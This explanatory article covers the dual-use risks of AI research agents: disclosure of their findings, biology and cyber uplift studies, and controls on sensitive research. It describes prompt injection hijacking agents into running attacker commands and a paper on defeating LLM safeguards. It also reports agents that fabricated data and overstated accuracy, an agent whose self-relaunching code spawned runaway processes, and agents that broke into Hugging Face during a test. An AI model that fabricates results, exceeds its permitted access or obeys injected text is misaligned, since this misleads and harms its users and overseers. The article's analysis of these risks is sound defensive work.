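# Dual-Use Risks of AI Research Agents and the Disclosure of the Weaknesses They Find

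## What AI research agents do and why their findings can be dangerous

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out several stages of a research project itself, from forming the idea to running the experiment and writing up the results. Developers and journalists also call these systems AI scientists or artificial scientists. Most current ones combine a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with tools for searching papers, running code or operating laboratory machines. Their makers hope the agents will speed up science, and in 2026 they have begun to do so. But research also uncovers dangerous information, such as a flaw in widely used software or a way around an AI model's safeguards, and an agent can find it for whoever is running the agent.

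Zochi, an agent from the company Intology, was an early case in 2025. Its human team gave it only a broad topic, new ways of defeating the safeguards that stop language models from giving harmful answers. Zochi chose a direction, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted a paper describing a weakness in the safeguards of several language models. The humans drew the figures, fixed the formatting, rechecked the results and answered the reviewers. ACL, a leading conference on language technology that takes roughly one submission in five, accepted the paper for its main proceedings. In May 2026, the catalogue entry *Zochi (Intology)* rated this as the strongest outside validation of any system in the catalogue, but noted that the public code lags behind the system Intology describes and that nobody has separately tested how well Zochi does in other fields.

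A paper like that helps both the people who build safeguards and the people who want to beat them. In response, Intology said it follows responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure, which means privately telling those who can fix a weakness before publishing it. It also said it prioritizes research that strengthens AI safety. When it announced the paper, it did not say which developers it had warned or how far in advance.

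### From the reading to the write-up

Many AI systems help scientists without being research agents. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) reserves the term "AI scientist" for a system that carries out the whole research cycle. Such a system holds scientific knowledge, forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses. King classes a program that summarises papers on request as only an assistant. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) require a system to carry out only one stage of research, provided the system and not a human selects the next action within it. This lower bar is relevant to assessing danger, because an agent that only searches programs for flaws can produce a hazardous result without writing a paper.

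An AI research agent usually starts by searching the literature. It pulls out methods and findings, and looks for gaps or for links between papers whose authors never read each other's work. Researchers did this before language models existed. In 1986, as King recounts, Don Swanson connected published work on fish oil and blood viscosity to published work on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and arrived at a medical hypothesis that no single paper contained. An agent can do this across thousands of papers. Combining harmless papers could also produce a harmful idea, which makes it hard to say in advance which papers are sensitive.

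The next step is to form a hypothesis. Some agents generate many candidates and have other agents criticise and rank them before anyone spends money on a test. Not all the candidates are new. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes how The AI Scientist, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI, could write up an idea without noticing that somebody had already explored it. The same agent once came up with an idea for which a human team later won praise.

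The test happens in software or in a laboratory. In software, the agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. This step needs containment. The AI Scientist, for example, wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew uncontrollably. In a laboratory, the agent chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the agent receives the measurements. King's machine Adam did this with yeast genetics in the 2000s, well before language models. His later machine Eve screened possible drugs.

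Then the agent analyses the data and decides whether to revise the hypothesis, repeat the test or stop. Errors at this stage are hard to spot from outside. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested two agents on a dataset to which they had added enough noise to make near-perfect accuracy impossible. One agent, a later version of The AI Scientist, reported accuracy of 95 and sometimes 100 percent. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, both agents seem at times to have made up data and then reported the analysis as if they had used the original. Better models have come out since that test.

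The last step is the write-up, which often includes a simulated peer review. People still tend to step in at this stage. With *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), for instance, human researchers produced a paper on training neural networks, then thoroughly checked and edited the manuscript before the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted it as a main talk.

### What the agents could do by late 2026

On 16 October 2026, an internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, found a new algorithm for 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices meets every condition in a long list, where each condition is about three of the choices. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption held by many computer scientists that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of choices. According to the provenance statement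 in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model produced 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output without human input. People later helped improve the presentation, and the result also exists in a form that a computer can check.

Automation of physical experiments is further behind, but it is also progressing. Wik (2026) reported in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that on 30 September, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced an AI laboratory for research on brewer's yeast. The researchers gave the system information on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. It then identified questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the outcomes and refined its account. The robot is King's Eve with language models and automated reasoning added. Humans still set the priorities, interpreted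 the results more broadly and handled ethical oversight. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect a similar division of labour to last.

A third case falls somewhere between these two. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), published on 20 October, reports that an internal Claude model designed small proteins meant to attach to scorpion toxins. The model worked from one prompt and four follow-ups, which Anthropic had developed with a financial research firm. Two outside companies tested 211 of the designs. Seventeen met the criteria for binding, across four of the five toxins, but none has yet been shown to neutralise venom, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026).

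Much of the difference between the 3-SAT result and the scorpion result comes from how easily answers can be checked. In mathematics and program search, a system can check candidate answers so easily that it can try huge numbers of them, whereas Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes biological tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, likewise find agents most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion they set beforehand. Many software flaws can be checked this way, since a tester can run the program and see whether it behaves incorrectly. On this reasoning, agents should get good at finding software weaknesses sooner than at anything that needs a wet laboratory.

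Outsiders often lack the materials to check an agent's findings. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found that 83 percent had released their code. Only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and the same share reported any method for checking that a finding was new. The sample is small and centres on computing research, and the figure for novelty checks relied more on judgement than the figure for code. Still, anyone who receives an agent's claim to have found a weakness should expect to do much of the verification themselves.

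### The vocabulary of dangerous findings

Knowledge or tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The scorpion work is an example. Skill at making one protein attach to another may lead to antivenoms, but it is not limited to helpful targets.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available means, and that comparison is hard to make. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed working binders for 14 of 15 protein targets, a job that used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. But Horsman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude did this by running specialist design programs that protein engineers already use every day. He thought the new part was that someone with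 no training in protein design could now direct those programs in ordinary language. This gives a novice much more uplift than an expert. The novice would still need money, since the run took 12,500 hours on high-end AI chips and, by Horsman's guess, another $100,000 or more in laboratory tests. It also relied on a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, full of practical advice on running a design campaign, which Anthropic has since published.

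An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Zochi's paper poses one because the more accurately it describes the weakness, the more useful it is to a reader who intends harm.

The remaining terms come from software security, and one invented example covers them all. Suppose thousands of products include a free program for opening image files, and its maintainer, the person or group responsible for a piece of software, is a single unpaid volunteer. An agent discovers that a certain kind of malformed image makes the program reveal files it should keep private. This flaw is a vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owners meant to prevent. An image that succeeds in revealing the files is an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. The flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, until the volunteer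 hears about it. The volunteer's corrected version contains a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability. If the agent's operator writes to the volunteer about the flaw on 1 March and publishes it on 1 June, the three months between are the disclosure window.

Unreleased Claude models found a new quantum attack on certain problems in lattice cryptography, a family of methods for protecting data even from future quantum computers. Anthropic shared the results privately with several cryptographers on 16 November 2026 and published them on 30 November. The cryptographers published their assessment the same day, in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They judged that, against the current US standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical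 reach. They also expect it to improve soon. An MIT cryptographer quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth". The two-week disclosure window gave specialists time to work out that the attack posed no present danger before the public heard of it.

### Two questions that people run together

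Arguments about AI research agents often confuse the question of what an agent may research with the question of what people should do with a dangerous result once it exists. The first question concerns topics, tools and users, and it falls mainly to governments and to the companies that build or run agents, who have to answer it before the work starts. The second falls to whoever already holds the finding and has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail.

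Intology has committed to favouring research that strengthens safety, which guides what it studies, and to responsible disclosure, which guides what it does afterwards. Choosing safety research does not settle how to disclose the results, since a project meant to make AI models safer still ended with a description of how their safeguards fail.

Some harm would come from the research itself, and disclosure rules would not prevent it. In 2024, as The Stack reported, The AI Scientist's developers warned that a similar system in a biology laboratory without proper safety mechanisms could create dangerous viruses or poisons before anyone could intervene. They added that a system told to build interesting software might produce malware. They recommended strict sandboxing, which means running the agent in a closed computing environment with limited storage and internet access. King similarly worries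 about agents that connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

Limits on topics can also miss dangerous findings. Hardly anyone would have put 3-SAT on a list of sensitive subjects. But OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis independently at about the same time as Claude, and by the end of November that refutation had led to new attacks on structured lattices, the type that underlies several of the US standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions these attacks in a footnote. They improve on exponential time only slightly, but a rule restricting agents to harmless-looking topics would not have stopped them, and someone would still have had to decide how to handle them.

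In practice, whoever built the agent often makes both decisions, and not every builder has thought about them. Small and medium-sized AI firms commonly told the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) that dual use was seldom a high priority for them, and that the biggest AI companies were much better placed to deal with it.

There are four broad positions on how to manage these risks. Some people would restrict sensitive research by keeping agents, or most of their users, away from subjects where a single result could do enormous harm. Others would direct agents toward defence and have them deliberately look for weaknesses early, so that repairs are ready before attackers arrive. Advocates of coordinated disclosure expect dangerous findings to keep coming, and want each finder to privately tell whoever can repair the fault, then publish later on agreed terms. Supporters of open publication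 argue that attackers will often find the same things anyway, and that wide access to results and to the agents themselves lets more people check the findings and fix the weaknesses.

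## How a research agent could be turned to harmful work

Each of these positions handles some kinds of misuse better than others. Checking who may use an agent, for instance, does not protect an honest user whose agent a stranger has hijacked. Harm could arise in five main ways: a user has harmful aims, someone reverses the objective of a harmless search, someone splits a harmful project into steps that each look harmless, someone hijacks an agent through the material it reads, or legitimate work produces a dangerous result nobody wanted.

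### Five routes to harm

Most obviously, someone who wants to do damage can get an agent to help. This is already happening in computer security. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use agent software designed for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. They run it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers, so a company's refusal to help may not stop them. One such package, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission. None of the weaknesses in these attacks was new, but the agents succeeded because they searched faster and more thoroughly than people do.

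A well-known example of the reversed search predates current agents. In 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company, agreed to give a talk on misuse at a conference set up by the Swiss government. The company had software that proposed new drug molecules, scoring each candidate up for useful biological activity and down for predicted toxicity. For the talk, the researchers changed the scoring to reward toxicity. In under six hours the software generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in the training data, and many others were new. The researchers had worked in the field for decades without considering that their tools could do this. They published the episode in 2022 as a warning and withheld the details of their method.

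The experiment produced only a list of candidate molecules. Nobody made any of them or checked whether they could be made, and the experiment did not address large-scale production or delivery. The toxicity figures were predictions, which tend to be least reliable for molecules quite unlike those used to train the model, as these were. A search that keeps only the top scorers will also pick up candidates that the model has misjudged. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn that autonomous agents are especially good at finding answers that satisfy a simulation without meeting the real aim.

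But it did show that a tool for avoiding poisons has to contain knowledge about poisons, and that using this knowledge to find them instead took very little effort. The software was not a research agent, since people set the objective, changed the scoring and looked through the output. An agent that can operate such software could do much of that work for someone who does not know how.

Splitting up a harmful project exploits the way agents normally work. Language models often refuse a request whose purpose is plainly harmful, but an agent breaks a goal into small tasks and passes them to tools or other agents, and a small task may not reveal the goal. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) contrasts a model that refuses a whole request with an agent that works on the same request in parts. The parts can also pass through services run by different companies, none of which sees the rest. Checking each request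 separately can therefore miss the project. To catch it, someone has to look at the sequence of steps, the tools the agent can use and what happens to its output.

In a hijacking, the user has no harmful aims. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, demonstrated this on agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents were checking whether a stranger's open-source code was safe to use, a job that vendors often advertise. Text planted in the material made the agents run the attacker's commands on the user's machine. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model cannot reliably distinguish the data it is reading from the instructions it should follow. A research agent is constantly exposed to it because it reads papers, code and datasets by people its user has never met.

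Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that nobody should use an agent that takes in untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. Taken literally, that would rule out most agents that do computational research, because they need to read widely and run code. The demonstration shows only that existing defences failed against an attack on a common and supposedly defensive use, not how often such attacks would succeed in practice. Their view that better models cannot fix the problem is a judgement about how language models are built, and others may find ways to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

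Finally, an agent can come across something dangerous during honest work, such as the 3-SAT algorithm with its unexpected consequences for encryption. An agent may also use harmful methods on an ordinary assignment, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Screening users for bad intentions would not have helped in either case.

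### What novices could do in a laboratory

How much an agent helps somebody who takes such a route has to be measured separately. For biology, the best public evidence on this uplift comes from a laboratory study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet without the models.

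The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody told them which methods, equipment or ingredients to use. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers add to block dangerous answers. The people who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

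The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models (5.2 percent) and five people without them (6.6 percent) completed all three. The trial detected no difference between the groups.

People who had the models did better on most of the smaller measures. Among them, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They were also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it.

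Part of the trouble was that so few people completed the central tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent in the internet group and 40 percent in the model group. They calculated that, with the low rates they got, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

A larger trial in 2025 would have fixed the statistics, but it would still have tested 2025 models. The participants mostly asked questions and then had to work out how to use the answers. When they needed to choose DNA fragments and ingredients, the models often got the sequences wrong, and a novice would have struggled to notice. Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biology systems have since reduced such errors. By August 2026, Claude could run professional protein-design programs itself. It would be risky to assume that a late-2026 agent would fail where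 a mid-2025 chatbot did, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the best models.

Nobody has a good measure of how quickly AI help at the laboratory bench is improving. There is one for computer security, although it may not apply to laboratory work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates the length of the security tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would double about three times in the 15 months after the trial ended, to roughly eight times what it was.

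The institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute assessed written plans, whereas Hong and colleagues measured whether people could carry out the work themselves, so the finding contradicts their null result less than it seems to.

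### The international assessment of biology and chemistry

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a much broader review, shows the same gap between knowing and doing. It drew on more than 100 experts and was mandated by the countries that attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley, England. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia commentator's notes on the report's biology section, cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures.

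That same model was available to the people in the Cambridge trial, but most of them failed to complete the central tasks, and they did no better overall than people without it. An expert-written exam question already contains the relevant details in the right technical words, whereas a novice at the bench has to notice what has gone wrong, describe it and judge the answer. In the trial, 40 percent of those with the models never uploaded a photograph. So the score is good evidence of what o3 knows but rather poor evidence of what a beginner can do with it. It could be a better guide to what trained biologists can do, since they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, but the trial did not test them.

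The international report also covers specialised biological AI tools, many of which an agent could operate for its user. Of the highest-performing tools, 23 percent have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open source. Only 3 percent of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards. Researchers have used such tools to design a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Tomašev and colleagues mention that designing such viruses might help against antibiotic resistance, so there are strong medical reasons to continue this work.

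The report does not conclude that biological attacks have become easy. AI Governance Tracker's summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists the biological and chemical risk as "uncertain". Material barriers may still hold people back, but it is hard to assess how much.

### What the models did to a test network

The AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can attack computer networks by using simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

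The AI Security Institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

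*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 worth of computing on that test, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title was the fastest run, which cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. A research agent follows much the same cycle in science, but here the aim was to break into the network.

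Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions, which matter a good deal for interpreting the results. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. It had automated security controls but no security team to watch and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they still had no login details. In effect, the models started as an intruder who already had a foothold, so the runs tested their ability to move through a network more than their ability to get into one from outside.

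Some of these conditions made the task harder, such as the lack of internet access and the smaller network, which offers fewer ways in. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The lack of a security team seems the most serious gap. King observes that nature does not try to deceive a scientist, but an intelligent opponent in cybersecurity may. Zero Energy had no such opponent while the models were working, so it was a little more like a scientific problem than a real attack would be.

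Tests on real products show the same jump in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding zero-days in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on challenges rated easy and from 17 to 39 percent on those rated hard, but neither model solved any in the top tier.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. One way a model can reach that level is by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. The AI Security Institute thinks its results support the rating. The rating seems fair for the model's ability with its safeguards off, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

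### Skill, materials and organisation

Sceptics about biological misuse can accept all these results, because they argue that information was never the main obstacle. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. King thinks humans are still better at this kind of experimental understanding. In the Cambridge trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because it let them watch someone do the work.

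The trial also left out several real obstacles. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the ingredients in stock, and they did the tasks separately. Someone working in secret would first have to find the money, space and materials, and then make every stage work with the next.

Organisation is another obstacle, and money does not remove it. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) recounts that the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes had trouble coordinating large teams in secret. Both were state programmes with far more resources than a terrorist group is likely to have. The same difficulty has probably held terrorist groups back too.

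This is a strong case against the idea that a chatbot turns anyone into a weapons maker, but a weaker one against the same claim about agents. First, an agent can do the work of several specialists, so fewer people have to be recruited and trusted. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* made this point in 2023, when it was mostly a prediction. Second, the paper expected laboratory robots to take over some of the work that now needs manual skill.

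The other reason comes from the trial itself. Growing cells was expected to be difficult because it depends heavily on tacit skill, yet more than half of the people without AI help succeeded. Assembling DNA went much worse than expected, partly because it was difficult to choose the right sequences and ingredients. Better models could solve that problem, since it is one of information. Producing the virus also went badly, so hands-on skill may well remain a barrier, but the trial does not support the view that it is the only important one.

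*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, offers a way to reconcile much of this by distinguishing between providing information and being able to carry out the science. Current agents are good at planning long projects and at working with robots or software that follow set procedures. They are still poor at delicate handling, interpreting ambiguous physical results and troubleshooting open-ended problems. An agent is therefore much more useful to someone who already has an automated laboratory than to someone working at home without one.

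On this view, the near-term danger comes from capable groups that have the right equipment. The paper's main concerns are well-funded groups outside government and some kinds of misuse against agriculture. It proposes controls at the point where a digital plan becomes physical work, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Its case would weaken if agents became good at the messy parts of laboratory work or if automated laboratories became easy to hire. But it fits the Cambridge result fairly well, since those participants had neither the expertise nor the robots.

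### Why attacks on computers are further along

Nearly all the barriers to biological misuse described in these arguments are absent from computer security. An agent attacking a network needs no ingredients, manual skill or laboratory. It plans the attack, carries it out and sees the result entirely on computers, so it gets the quick checks that biology lacks. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that this gap will close by itself, since AI makes ideas very easy to generate but testing them physically remains as expensive as before unless somebody invests in better facilities.

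Anyone who has a working exploit can copy it with almost no effort and try it on every system with the same weakness. Success in biology is harder to repeat, because laboratory skill mostly stays with the person who has it and each new batch of material takes more work. A better model can therefore raise the threat to computers almost as soon as attackers get hold of it, whereas its effect in biology depends on people and equipment that the model does not supply.

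Attackers are not yet doing in practice all that the best models can do in tests. The NCSC said the tools in the recent wave of attacks were easy to detect because they make so much noise on a network, and that basic security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also warned that future tools might be stealthier. The agency responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says AI progress is changing the risk calculation for every organisation.

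Evidence is also much easier to collect for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. The AI Security Institute can build a fake company, let a model attack it a dozen times and count the successes. Biologists cannot responsibly ask novices to make a dangerous virus, so they have to use harmless substitutes, written tests and tests of separate steps in the process. Each leaves out something important, and uncertainty about how much models help novices may last even if the models improve quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making weapons.

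## The case for restricting sensitive research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added those safeguards before anyone had shown that their models could help a novice make a weapon. People who favour restricting sensitive research think that is the right order. A laboratory that needlessly holds back a harmless result can still publish it later, but it can never take back published instructions for a dangerous virus. If the worst outcome is also permanent, they argue, avoiding it justifies many unnecessary delays.

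### Knowledge that nobody can take back

Much of the vocabulary for this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguished several ways in which true information can lead to harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs to work out the details. Sometimes just learning that something can be done is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing to information that is already public. Someone who wants to do damage has a vast number of methods to look through, and a paper that picks out the most promising ones saves them much of the search.

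Attention hazards are especially relevant to research agents because they are good at sifting and ranking. An agent that read thousands of public papers and listed the most dangerous combinations would reveal no secret, but the list could be more useful to an attacker than the papers. Idea hazards are hard to avoid even for careful people. When Collaborations Pharmaceuticals published its warning about toxic molecules, it withheld the details of its method, but the warning necessarily revealed the idea.

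Part of Bostrom's argument applies even to research done in secret. He suggests that a country far ahead in weapons technology may be unable to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. If so, inventing new weapons faster does not lengthen its lead, because its rivals follow more quickly, and everyone has more destructive weapons sooner. An AI company that trains a model to find zero-days could be in a similar position.

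Bostrom catalogued harms without trying to weigh them against the benefits of openness. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may conclude that the hidden information is valuable. A detailed public list of topics that agents must refuse would have this problem.

Restricting research by mistake can also do irreversible harm, because patients may die while a useful treatment is delayed. This doesn't defeat the argument, but it is a reason to limit restrictions to subjects where the possible harm is enormous and the benefit of the particular research is modest.

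### Why the least cautious laboratory decides

A second argument applies even if everyone involved means well. Suppose several laboratories make the same dangerous discovery, and each honestly asks whether publishing it would do more good than harm. Their estimates will differ, so if publication would be harmful, most may judge correctly and stay silent, but the most optimistic laboratory may still publish, in which case the others' silence does not prevent the harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise whenever any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everybody.

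A small example shows how quickly the risk grows. Take ten laboratories, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. Each has a 95 percent chance of staying silent. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 percent, which leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one publishes. For N laboratories that each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does so is

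$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If fifty laboratories each have an independent 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 92 percent. For ten laboratories to be as safe as one, each would have to cut its chance of error from 5 percent to about half a percent. Research agents make this worse by letting more groups reach the same finding. Two companies' models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at about the same time, so neither company could have kept that result secret by itself.

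The formula assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Laboratories that rely on the same AI model for advice might share its blind spots. The chance that at least one of them errs would then be lower, but the chance that they all err would be higher, and asking each other for a second opinion would help less.

Bostrom and colleagues also give real cases. Only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works until the late 1970s, when staff at a magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to judge that decision. They are more confident in judging Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not, and Austin went ahead because he thought a few rabbits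 could do little harm.

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. Laboratories can, for example, compare their reasoning before deciding, although if the information is hazardous, the comparison may itself spread it. Each can also demand a wider margin of safety. In one version of the philosophers' model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever they estimate the benefit to be above zero, but if four people can each act separately, each should wait until their estimate is one standard deviation above zero.

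The laboratories could also vote and accept the result. If the ten laboratories in the example needed a majority to publish, at least six would have to make the same mistake. The chance of that is about three in a million if they err independently. Something close to this happened in mid-1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for continuing the work.

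Agreement is harder to reach across borders. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone simply obeys national law, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the research is the most likely to allow it. This is a serious problem for any plan to restrict AI research agents, because their developers are spread over several countries.

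The philosophers also admit that history does not fit the argument well. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, draws on this admission to argue that the historical record favours people who act alone.

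Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars used to be far too deferential to authority, so a bias toward acting alone was a useful correction. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so the correction may no longer be needed. The second answer seems stronger for ordinary science, but neither is needed for extreme cases, such as a pathogen that could kill millions. A long run of good outcomes from bold publication is weak evidence in such cases, because one bad outcome of that size could outweigh all the rest.

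### Controls from the training data to the laboratory

Developers and governments can restrict an agent at several points. The earliest is before training, when a developer can leave hazardous material out of the data. The model then cannot reproduce a paper it was not trained on, and this protection remains even if someone removes the model's tendency to refuse requests. But an agent may find the paper by searching the literature, or work out the missing part from what it does know. Vaccine researchers may also need the omitted material.

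The next control is refusal, where the developer trains the model to turn down requests on certain subjects. This stops people who ask openly, but it works less well against someone who disguises a request or splits it into steps that look harmless.

To catch a project that someone has split up, a developer can monitor the agent while it works. A second program follows the agent's plan, its use of tools and its exchanges with other agents, and can intervene when the steps are dangerous in combination. The developer or user can also limit the agent's tools. OpenAI advises users of its coding agent GPT-5.3-Codex to limit the agent's internet access to trusted sites, and has trained the model to avoid destroying data. Such limits also help against hijacking.

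A company can also verify who its users are. It might ask for proof of identity, employer details and a reason for needing the model, then give approved users abilities that it withholds from the public. This is a form of tiered access, in which only people who pass stricter checks receive more hazardous information or abilities. It is useful because defenders and attackers can ask the same question about a software flaw, and the company may not be able to tell them apart from the wording.

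A laboratory can require a person to approve a risky experiment before it begins. Many teams already keep people closely involved, though mostly because the teams don't trust the agents to get things right. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of agents in everyday use, most of which ran for only a few steps before a human intervened. If teams keep people involved only because agents are unreliable, they may stop once the agents improve. A laboratory that wants approval to guard against misuse will have to require it separately, and the approver will need enough time and knowledge to understand the experiment.

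The last control before a biological experiment is the company that makes the synthetic DNA. It can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer. This screening works regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used, but it does not protect against cyberattacks.

Several controls together are harder to evade than one, but they also stop more legitimate research. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action, so the group acts less often than it should. If a project has to pass six independent checks, and each wrongly stops 5 percent of good projects, together they will stop about 26 percent.

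Governments have long used a slower kind of control in the life sciences. The United States has reviewed dual-use research mainly through public funding. Scientists identify proposed experiments that fall into listed categories, their institution assesses the risks, and the funding agency can require precautions or refuse the money. In May 2025, the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* suspended federal funding for some dangerous experiments and required officials to revise or replace the 2024 review policy.

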